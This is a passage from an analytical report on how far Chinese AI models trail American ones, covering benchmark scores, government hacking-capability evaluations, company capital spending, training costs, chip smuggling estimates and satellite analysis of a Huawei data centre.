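These lags average about six and a half months, so Chinese labs roughly kept pace through the first half of 2026.

The lag for any one model is much less certain than the average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about a quarter of a point below GPT-5. If it had scored half a point higher, the first American model to match it would have been GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would have been two months shorter. The error range for Qwen3.7-Max runs from 150.8 to 160.4, which is about eight months of progress at the frontier's pace since September 2024, estimated by Epoch AI at 14 points a year. The ranges for American models are similarly wide and skewed upwards, so much of the uncertainty is probably in the scale itself and cancels out when comparing two models.

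scaling01 also fitted trend lines to the scores, which avoids the jumps between releases. By that method Kimi K3 was 6.1 months behind.

### The American jump in autumn 2026

The top score then rose unusually fast. The highest in the August data was 161.3, for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had risen by nearly 13 points in under seven months, or about 23 points a year. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

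Claude Fable 5.2 scores 18.5 points higher than Kimi K3, whose score is unofficial. Part of the gap is because Kimi K3 came out four months earlier, and Moonshot and Alibaba have since released Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max. A Chinese model would need to score around 161, the level of GPT-5.5 Pro, to be about seven months behind in early December. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach 160 by March 2027. If none did so until March, the lag would be 10 or 11 months, towards the long end of the historical range.

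The forward-looking gap has probably already grown. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's models were improving by 13.8 points a year. At that pace, starting from Kimi K3, Moonshot would reach 174 in November 2027, a year after Anthropic. The projection is crude, because Moonshot could speed up too and Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in. For example, Qwen3-Max scored 145 in the earlier data, 144 in August and 142 in Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max*, where the best score of any model was 173. The difference between a July score and a November one can therefore be off by a few points.

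### Government tests

The US government tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. NIST also describes CAISI as a key element in advancing American leadership in AI, so CAISI might be inclined to judge Chinese models unfavorably.

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek-V4-Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The test covered nine benchmarks in five areas and placed the model roughly level with GPT-5, according to Hong in Digital Today. Epoch AI's scores also match it to GPT-5 and show nearly the same lag, so there is little sign that CAISI's mandate skewed this result.

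CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, using two main tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the leading American models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

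The second test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models managed six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so even a complete success is only weak evidence of how a model would perform against a well-protected company.

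The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which would have blocked some tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The results therefore compare the models' capabilities, and the difference in what an ordinary user could get them to do is smaller.

Kimi K3 got strong results on short, well-defined hacking tasks, such as certificate forgery and memory corruption, in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But in the government tests, it had trouble carrying a long attack through to the end.

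### Kimi K3 in its developer's tests and in others'

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Some of these wins are too small to mean much. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Moonshot AI reported 93.5% for Kimi K3 and 92.6% for Claude Fable 5, a difference of about two questions. All six models in the comparison scored between 91% and 94.1%, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

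The choice of benchmarks matters more. scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. None tested hacking or very long inputs, and none was a serious test of advanced mathematics. Outside testers then found Kimi K3 weakest in two of these areas, hacking and mathematics.

| Test | Who ran it | Kimi K3 | American models |
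|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, ranked by users' votes | Arena | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Office work with private files | Artificial Analysis | 1,543 | 1,574 (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, expert mathematics | Epoch AI | about 39% | close to 90% (best models) |
| Simulated network attack | CAISI and UK institute | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 steps (best models) |

The coding and mathematics figures come from The Decoder, which noted that no Chinese model had led the front-end coding ranking before. Kimi K3 placed ahead of every American model on sale in that ranking, but scaling01 points out that on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

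Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work whose tasks and files the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis keeps private. This is good evidence that the model did not merely learn the answers to public tests. However, it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

Alibaba's latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, led on only four of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other twelve, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

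### How far to trust the scores

A private test prevents a developer from training on the exact questions, but not on many similar ones. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can grade, and popular benchmarks consist largely of such tasks. thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and that after correcting for this, it performs about as expected for a Chinese model of its size. Training on American models' outputs may also have raised Chinese models' scores.

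The scores of small models are another reason for caution. Willison reported in August 2026 that an Alibaba Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. A version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters scored 53. Alibaba may have trained a remarkable small model, but the index may also reward skills that a small model can learn with enough practice and give too little weight to the broad knowledge of large models.

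Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses per task. In August, Qwen3.8-Max gained 468 points on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, and overtook Kimi K3. It did so by taking 64 steps per task, up from its predecessor's 14, and reading 15 times as much input, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. This may be a good way to get better results, but the extra computing is a burden for a company short of chips, and leaderboards that list only scores don't show it.

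Even scores on the same index can mislead if its makers change it. Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 on the Intelligence Index in August, while Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists a September release of the model at 34. The score dropped because the firm had moved to a harder version of the index.

Several of the large technology companies have few test results to check. The November leaderboards of Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, include models from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu but none from ByteDance, Huawei, Meituan or Xiaomi. ByteDance is the most serious omission because it discloses so little about its own models. The estimates of how far Chinese models lag therefore describe Alibaba and the specialist labs, mainly Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. ByteDance could be ahead of them without these tests showing it.

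American labs also hold back models. Anthropic gave its employees access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced it in April for selected organisations only. scaling01 converted Anthropic's figures into an index score of about 161, roughly what GPT-5.5 Pro scored when it went on sale on 23 April. Measuring from the date of internal access would therefore add two months to the lag of any Chinese model that reaches 161. It would not change Kimi K3's lag, because American models on general sale had already matched its lower score by early February.

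### Is the gap closing or widening?

The view that Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones became popular after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the release with earlier estimates that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple*. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old. It also found that Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than Kimi K2.6 and cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol.

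Using the Intelligence Index, scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half for Kimi K3, compared with five months on Epoch AI's index. The Intelligence Index uses hand-chosen weights and gives 58% of the total to agentic work and short coding problems. Epoch AI's index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, which makes it the better measure of general ability, though the Intelligence Index may better reflect what paying customers notice.

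The two indexes also lead to different forecasts. If the trends up to July continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's index.

In an earlier forum discussion, the estimated gap depended on the same choice of measure and on whether to count unreleased models. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* opens by claiming that the gap is less than two months, because Kimi K2.6 had slightly outscored the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on the Intelligence Index. Counting Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally, raised the estimate to about six months.

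The best recent evidence for a small gap is GDPval-AA, which covers 44 occupations. Graders compare two models' work without knowing which model produced which. In November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1,856, and Qwen4-Max seventh with 1,809. On the usual scale for such ratings, graders would prefer Claude's work to Kimi's about 51% of the time and to Qwen's about 58% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2, which holds the record on Epoch AI's index, but the difference was within the margin of error.

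Harder agentic tests show much larger differences. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboards cover long assignments in tax, healthcare and finance:

| Test | Best American model | Best Chinese model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1.6% (Tencent's Hy4 preview) |
| Healthcare | 48.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 6.4% (Tencent's Hy4 preview) |
| Finance | 42.5% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 17.0% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
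| Senior-level software engineering | 50.6% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 16.7% (Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) |

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max failed every attempt at the tax assignments. Qwen4-Max is missing from all four tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro from two, so the newest Chinese models might narrow the gap a little.

Scoring explains part of the contrast with GDPval-AA. In the tax test, an attempt counts only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. A model that always met 90% would score zero, even though a grader comparing two pieces of work side by side might hardly notice the difference. The stricter test is more relevant to a business that wants to hand over a tax return without checking it. Surge AI's results may make American models look somewhat better than they are, if labs that buy its data have trained on similar tasks. But Chinese models don't rank low on every Surge AI test. On its test of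 everyday questions, which doctors, lawyers and engineers grade, Kimi K3 scored 1,077, close to Claude Fable 5's 1,099 and well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 1,027.

The American lead on hard tasks also comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the software engineering test, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder.

These large gaps in scores correspond to lags of only a few months. In the finance test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 17.0% in October 2026, just short of the 18.3% scored by Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. That lag of about four months is shorter than the average on Epoch AI's index. In the healthcare test, Hy4 preview lagged Claude Fable 5, which scored 11.2%, by less than three months. The gaps in scores are so wide because the best American result more than doubled in finance and more than quadrupled in healthcare between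 June and September. The true lags may be longer, because Surge AI tested few American models from before June, and an older one might already have reached the Chinese scores.

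## What company accounts and budgets show

The largest known Chinese training runs are probably at least ten times smaller than the largest American ones, and company accounts help show whether a lack of money is the reason. Most comparisons use capital spending, which is money spent on assets that last several years, such as servers and buildings. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which are publicly listed, report it every quarter. ByteDance is private, so outsiders rely on leaks to the press for its figures.

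### Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu

All three listed companies spent far more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The table shows billions of yuan (about 6.7 yuan to the dollar).

| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 31.5 | 67.8 | 50.5 |
| Tencent | 13.0 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Baidu, without its video service iQIYI | 3.4 | 11.4 | 7.3 |

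Tencent's capital spending has grown the fastest. Its results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), implies spending of 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter, which the company then raised by more than half in each of the next two quarters. Tencent went from having 102 billion yuan more cash than debt in September 2025 to having 14 billion yuan more debt than cash a year later. Executives expect quarterly payments to stay near their current peak through 2027 and then fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

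饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026) reported that Alibaba's capital spending fell by a quarter between the spring and the summer. The drop may not mean much, because server purchases vary from quarter to quarter. Alibaba listed purchasing cycles among the reasons for the increase over 2025, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest more than 380 billion yuan (about $57 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Its capital spending was 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. Over the next two quarters the total rose to 244 billion. If the three years began in April 2025, Alibaba spent the equivalent of about 64% of the planned amount in half the time,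 though its capital spending also covers things outside the plan.

Alibaba's long-term target is 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. AI data centres usually cost tens of billions of dollars per gigawatt, including chips, so the three-year plan would pay for only a small part of that capacity. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, said in November that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing target.

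Baidu spends much less than the other two and has less to spend. Its advertising revenue fell 22% in a year, and its bank borrowing has risen from about 26 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 51 billion, according to 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026).

### ByteDance's reported budget

ByteDance seems to have raised its budget several times during 2026. In *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, Feng (2026) reported in May that the company had increased its planned capital spending for the year by at least 25%, and attributed part of the increase to higher memory chip prices. By September the company was discussing spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, according to reports from Bloomberg and other media cited in *银行"抢着借钱"，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026).

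The $70 billion figure came up again in November, when 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) reported that co-founder Zhang Yiming had told AI staff about a plan to invest up to that much. The report doesn't specify a period, so it may not confirm the annual budget. All these reports rely on anonymous sources, and because the figure is a maximum, ByteDance could spend much less.

### Comparison with American companies

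In September, 丁 put the combined 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $725 billion. The individual company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to about $740 billion. For the listed Chinese companies, the table shows April to September spending, doubled to give an annual figure.

| Company | 2026 capital spending, billions of dollars | Basis |
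|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | Company plan |
| Alphabet | up to 205 | Company plan |
| Microsoft | 170 | Company plan |
| Meta | up to 145 | Company plan |
| ByteDance | up to 70 | Press reports |
| Tencent | 40 | Two quarters, doubled |
| Alibaba | 35 | Two quarters, doubled |
| Baidu | 6 | Two quarters, doubled |

The figures for the four Chinese companies total about $150 billion, a fifth of the American total, and nearly half of that is the unconfirmed maximum for ByteDance. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, according to BOFIT. The two ratios cover different companies and different kinds of spending, so they aren't evidence that the gap has halved.

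These figures are also not budgets for individual AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from the American companies in the table, while Alibaba and ByteDance train their own flagship models.

### Why capital spending is a poor measure of training

Much of the money goes on servers for customers. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in a year, and Baidu's revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled. Tencent told investors that it assigned more compute to chip rental and to selling access to models. Part of Alibaba's spending goes on servers that competing AI labs rent to train their own models.

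Some of Tencent's AI spending goes to choosing which adverts people see. The company partly blamed AI running costs when the gross margin of its advertising business fell from 57% to 52%. Its capital spending also includes land, offices and intellectual property.

Tencent also needs compute for inference. WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office work, processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, Hy4 preview would need about 10²⁵ FLOP a day to process them all without reusing earlier calculations, roughly what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. The true figure must be far lower, because agents repeatedly send the same text to the model, which lets Tencent reuse earlier calculations, and because smaller models can do some of the work. But even at a fiftieth of that rate, WorkBuddy would use as much compute every seven weeks as V4-Pro's pre-training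 did.

Capital spending includes a lot that isn't training, and it leaves out most rented computing, a serious omission for companies that reportedly train their best models in other companies' data centres in Southeast Asia. Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). The advance payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's entire capital spending. Tencent includes them in its operating cash flow, separately from its payments for capital spending. It didn't say how much was for rented chips, but companies normally book servers they buy as capital spending.

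Baidu's accounts show that the value of the premises and equipment it leases rose from 9.3 billion yuan to 25.3 billion in nine months. The company did not say what it had leased.

Alibaba said it was spending more partly because chip components had become more expensive, and Feng's sources gave a similar reason for ByteDance. BOFIT reports that the value of China's chip imports rose 58% in the first seven months of 2026 while the volume rose only about 8%, which implies that the average price rose about 46%. If Alibaba's costs had risen by that much, its 60% increase in third-quarter spending would have bought only about 10% more equipment. This is only an illustration, because the import figures cover chips of every kind and a shift towards expensive ones would also raise the average price. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects similar equipment to be much cheaper in 2028, according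 to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

### How much research computing goes to final training runs

Even within research budgets, most computing goes to work other than training the models that users see. The best evidence on Chinese companies comes from two specialist labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose what they spent on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, compares those sums with the estimated cost of the labs' final training runs.

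To get from FLOP to dollars, they used this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed Nvidia H800 chips, 15–35% utilisation in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Because a lab pays for research some months before releasing the resulting model, they matched each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later.

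| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Models released | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | January – December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024 – September 2025 | 12.3% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | From an earlier Epoch AI estimate | 9.6% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A lab that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what already works, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

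These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is a lower bound because the researchers could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the research total. Z.ai's total includes only the computing services it bought from others, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. The study also gives two utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and that training would have cost more at the lower range.

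These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments often leave chips idle between runs or while engineers fix bugs. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of the research spending at any of the three companies.

The same formula gives a cost of about $22 million for pre-training a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The range under the study's assumptions is $12 million to $54 million. If pre-training were only a tenth of the total research cost, that total would be about $220 million. By comparison, Tencent's capital spending was about $12 billion in a single quarter.

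A training run the size of xAI's Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost about $1.1 billion, or $11 billion including research in the same proportion. Tencent and ByteDance could afford that, although it would take a large part of their AI budgets. Finding the chips would be harder, because at the same utilisation the run would occupy about 260,000 H800s for three months.

### The shortage of spring 2026

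In the spring of 2026, Chinese AI companies could not serve all their customers. On 21 April, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) described developers and cloud companies limiting access and raising prices because demand had outgrown the supply of chips. An AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes alongside the article gives details for each company:

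- Z.ai cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of earlier levels in January, raised prices in February and March, and offered refunds in April.
- DeepSeek's service was down for nearly 12 hours in late March.
- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of Doubao over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips.
- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package in April, and the premium one often sold out.
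- Tencent and Baidu set periodic quotas for heavy users of their cloud services.

AI agents were a major cause. Z.ai's chief executive said agents such as OpenClaw used tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. BOFIT cites an official estimate that Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March, up from around 100 billion at the start of 2024.

Serving users and training models competed for chips, but most of these examples show companies limiting what users could do, so they are not evidence that serving users crowded out training. Alibaba seems to have put training first. According to the summary, its Qwen unit suspended non-essential work in several departments over the holiday to free up computing for training. No company has published how it divides its chips between the two uses, so it is unclear how much training any of them gave up.

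US export controls were not the only cause. In the same month, Anthropic stopped covering third-party tools such as OpenClaw under Claude subscriptions, because heavy use had made the subscriptions unprofitable. Caixin's summary also cites a worldwide shortage of manufacturing capacity at TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and Google.

The competition may have eased since then, at least at Tencent. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said in November that Chinese chips were producing far more tokens than the company had thought possible a year earlier, according to 第一财经. As Chinese chips take over more inference, more Nvidia chips are left for training. However, Tencent has also decided to rent out more of its chips, which leaves fewer for training.

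### Do low prices keep budgets small?

Reuters' autumn 2025 column *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* argues that Chinese companies spend less on AI because it earns them less. Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt cloud computing, and China accounts for only a tenth of global cloud sales. Competition among many rivals has also driven prices down. ByteDance had cut the price of Doubao to as little as $0.35 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged $5.63. Margins are therefore thin, investors are less enthusiastic, and companies prefer practical products to expensive attempts to reach the frontier. Weaker chips add to the problem because companies need more of them for the same result.

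Some of this is now out of date. The column's forecast for Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was in the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue, but the figure for the first nine months of 2026 was 27%. Analysts also expected Alibaba's cloud business to earn a margin of 9.2% in 2027, but the figures 饶 reports for the third quarter of 2026 give a margin of 14.5%. Alibaba has since merged its chip unit into that business, so the two margins aren't strictly comparable. Several companies had to turn customers away in the spring, and a company in that position has little reason to keep cutting prices.

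AI products still lose a lot of money, though. The Alibaba division that contains its model lab and the Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion. Tencent's operating profit would have been 15.2 billion yuan higher without its new AI products. On their own, these businesses could not pay for anything close to their current computing.

But they don't have to support themselves. Even after that loss, Tencent made an operating profit of 68 billion yuan in the quarter, by its preferred measure. ByteDance earned $20 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly less than in the same period of 2025, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Alibaba held 475 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June, according to its *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). In August it raised another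 HK$80 billion by selling shares.

Banks seem confident that the parent companies can repay their loans. ByteDance sought to borrow $20 billion and found enough willing lenders to increase the loan to $29.6 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The article also reports that the interest rate was among the lowest for comparable loans to Chinese technology companies.

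This support has limits. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, and Wu doesn't expect Alibaba's cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028. ByteDance's net profit margin fell from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). The parents are also smaller than their American rivals. Tencent's revenue for 2026 will be about $120 billion, just over half of what Amazon plans to invest.

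Low AI revenue is therefore a good explanation for why Chinese companies build fewer data centres than American ones, but not for the size of their training runs, at least at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, where a final run costs little compared with other spending. It explains the size of Baidu's runs better, because Baidu's main business is shrinking, and those of the specialist labs best, because they have no parent company to cover their losses. Z.ai, one of these labs, recently sought $5 billion from investors, about a sixth of what ByteDance borrowed from banks in a single loan.

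## Counts of chips, factories and data centres

The largest Chinese companies could pay for much bigger training runs than any they are known to have carried out, if they could get the chips. Outsiders estimate the supply from customs records, chipmakers' sales, satellite images and company statements. Their estimates suggest that the chips located in China at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 2 million H100s, just under a tenth of the world's AI compute. The estimates are much less informative about which companies have the chips.

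### The national total

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the group's database of chip imports, updated in November 2026, which combines customs records with data on Chinese production. It puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's share excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

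ChinaTalk's estimate, which included rented chips as well as legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The world total at the time was about 20 million.

The official Chinese figure is lower than outside estimates. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a national total of 788 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic by June 2025, which equals about 800,000 H100s. The market-research firm IDC expected the equivalent of about 1.05 million H100s by the end of that year, close to the roughly 1.2 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for chips China had made itself or bought legally by then. The official total presumably leaves out most smuggled chips, which would explain much of the difference.

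Since the United States tightened its export controls in 2025, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated performance, according to Epoch AI. Legal imports have barely recovered. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 Nvidia H200s have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. He thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's compute.

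### Estimating the smuggled chips

The number of smuggled chips is the least certain part of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the compute inside China, and about as much as the American lab xAI had at the time.

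Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false or overstated allegations, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave 530,000. The second method started with the black market inside China, where reporters had counted dozens of sellers. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by a plausible volume for each and added an allowance for buyers who smuggle their own chips, which gave 700,000. The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring but not conclusive, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence and the detection rate is a guess.

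The evidence depends heavily on one disputed case. The Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Those missing chips account for well over a third of the compute in Epoch AI's documented cases. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, according to Grunewald, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

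Customs records provide a separate check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The mismatch with Taiwan is much larger, as China reports receiving 75 times the value of servers that Taiwan reports sending (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

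Such gaps don't prove smuggling, since ordinary servers, which China may import freely, have the same customs code. The prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. They conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 and its share of a server use a little over a kilowatt, so 1.5 gigawatts would be more than a million H100-equivalents. That is well above Epoch AI's middle estimate, but it includes chips that arrived in 2026.

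### What satellite images show at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. The estimate is based on the site's cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite images, unlike the chips.

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling equipment limits how much power a building can use. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye ruled them out as sites for powerful AI chips. They estimated that four other buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment, based on the type, size and number of their cooling units.

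Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. Satellite images showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured smears where fans had moved during the exposure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the area, which gives 170 megawatts for the three buildings.

The researchers then used Huawei's estimated sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the site's estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The fourth building should raise the total to 104,000 by the end of December 2026, and another building under construction could bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

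The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much compute as Horinger when Cottier and Bye compared them. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, 18 times as much as Horinger. Even the top of Horinger's error range is less than a tenth of that estimate.

China may have bigger sites that nobody has found. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because the data cover only verified systems. But Cottier and Bye searched the main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: another Huawei campus at Wuhu and one belonging to the data-centre company VNET. They estimate that Horinger holds about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei has sold, so most of the rest must be spread over many other sites.

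Horinger is still large enough for any known training run by a Chinese company. At 30% utilisation, 81,000 H100-equivalents would repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in five days. A run the size of xAI's Grok 4 would take eight months, assuming Huawei kept every other customer off the site and its chips could work together at that scale.

### What each company holds

There seems to be no reliable public count of the chips individual Chinese companies have. Epoch AI (2026) uses Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and capital spending to estimate how many Nvidia chips the big American cloud companies own. This method wouldn't work well for Chinese companies because they get many of their chips through intermediaries.

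Capital spending gives a rough idea of scale. Horinger's three working buildings cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. The last column of the table shows how many H100-equivalents each company could buy at that price if all its 2026 capital spending went on such data centres.

| Company | What is known about its chips | A year's spending, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
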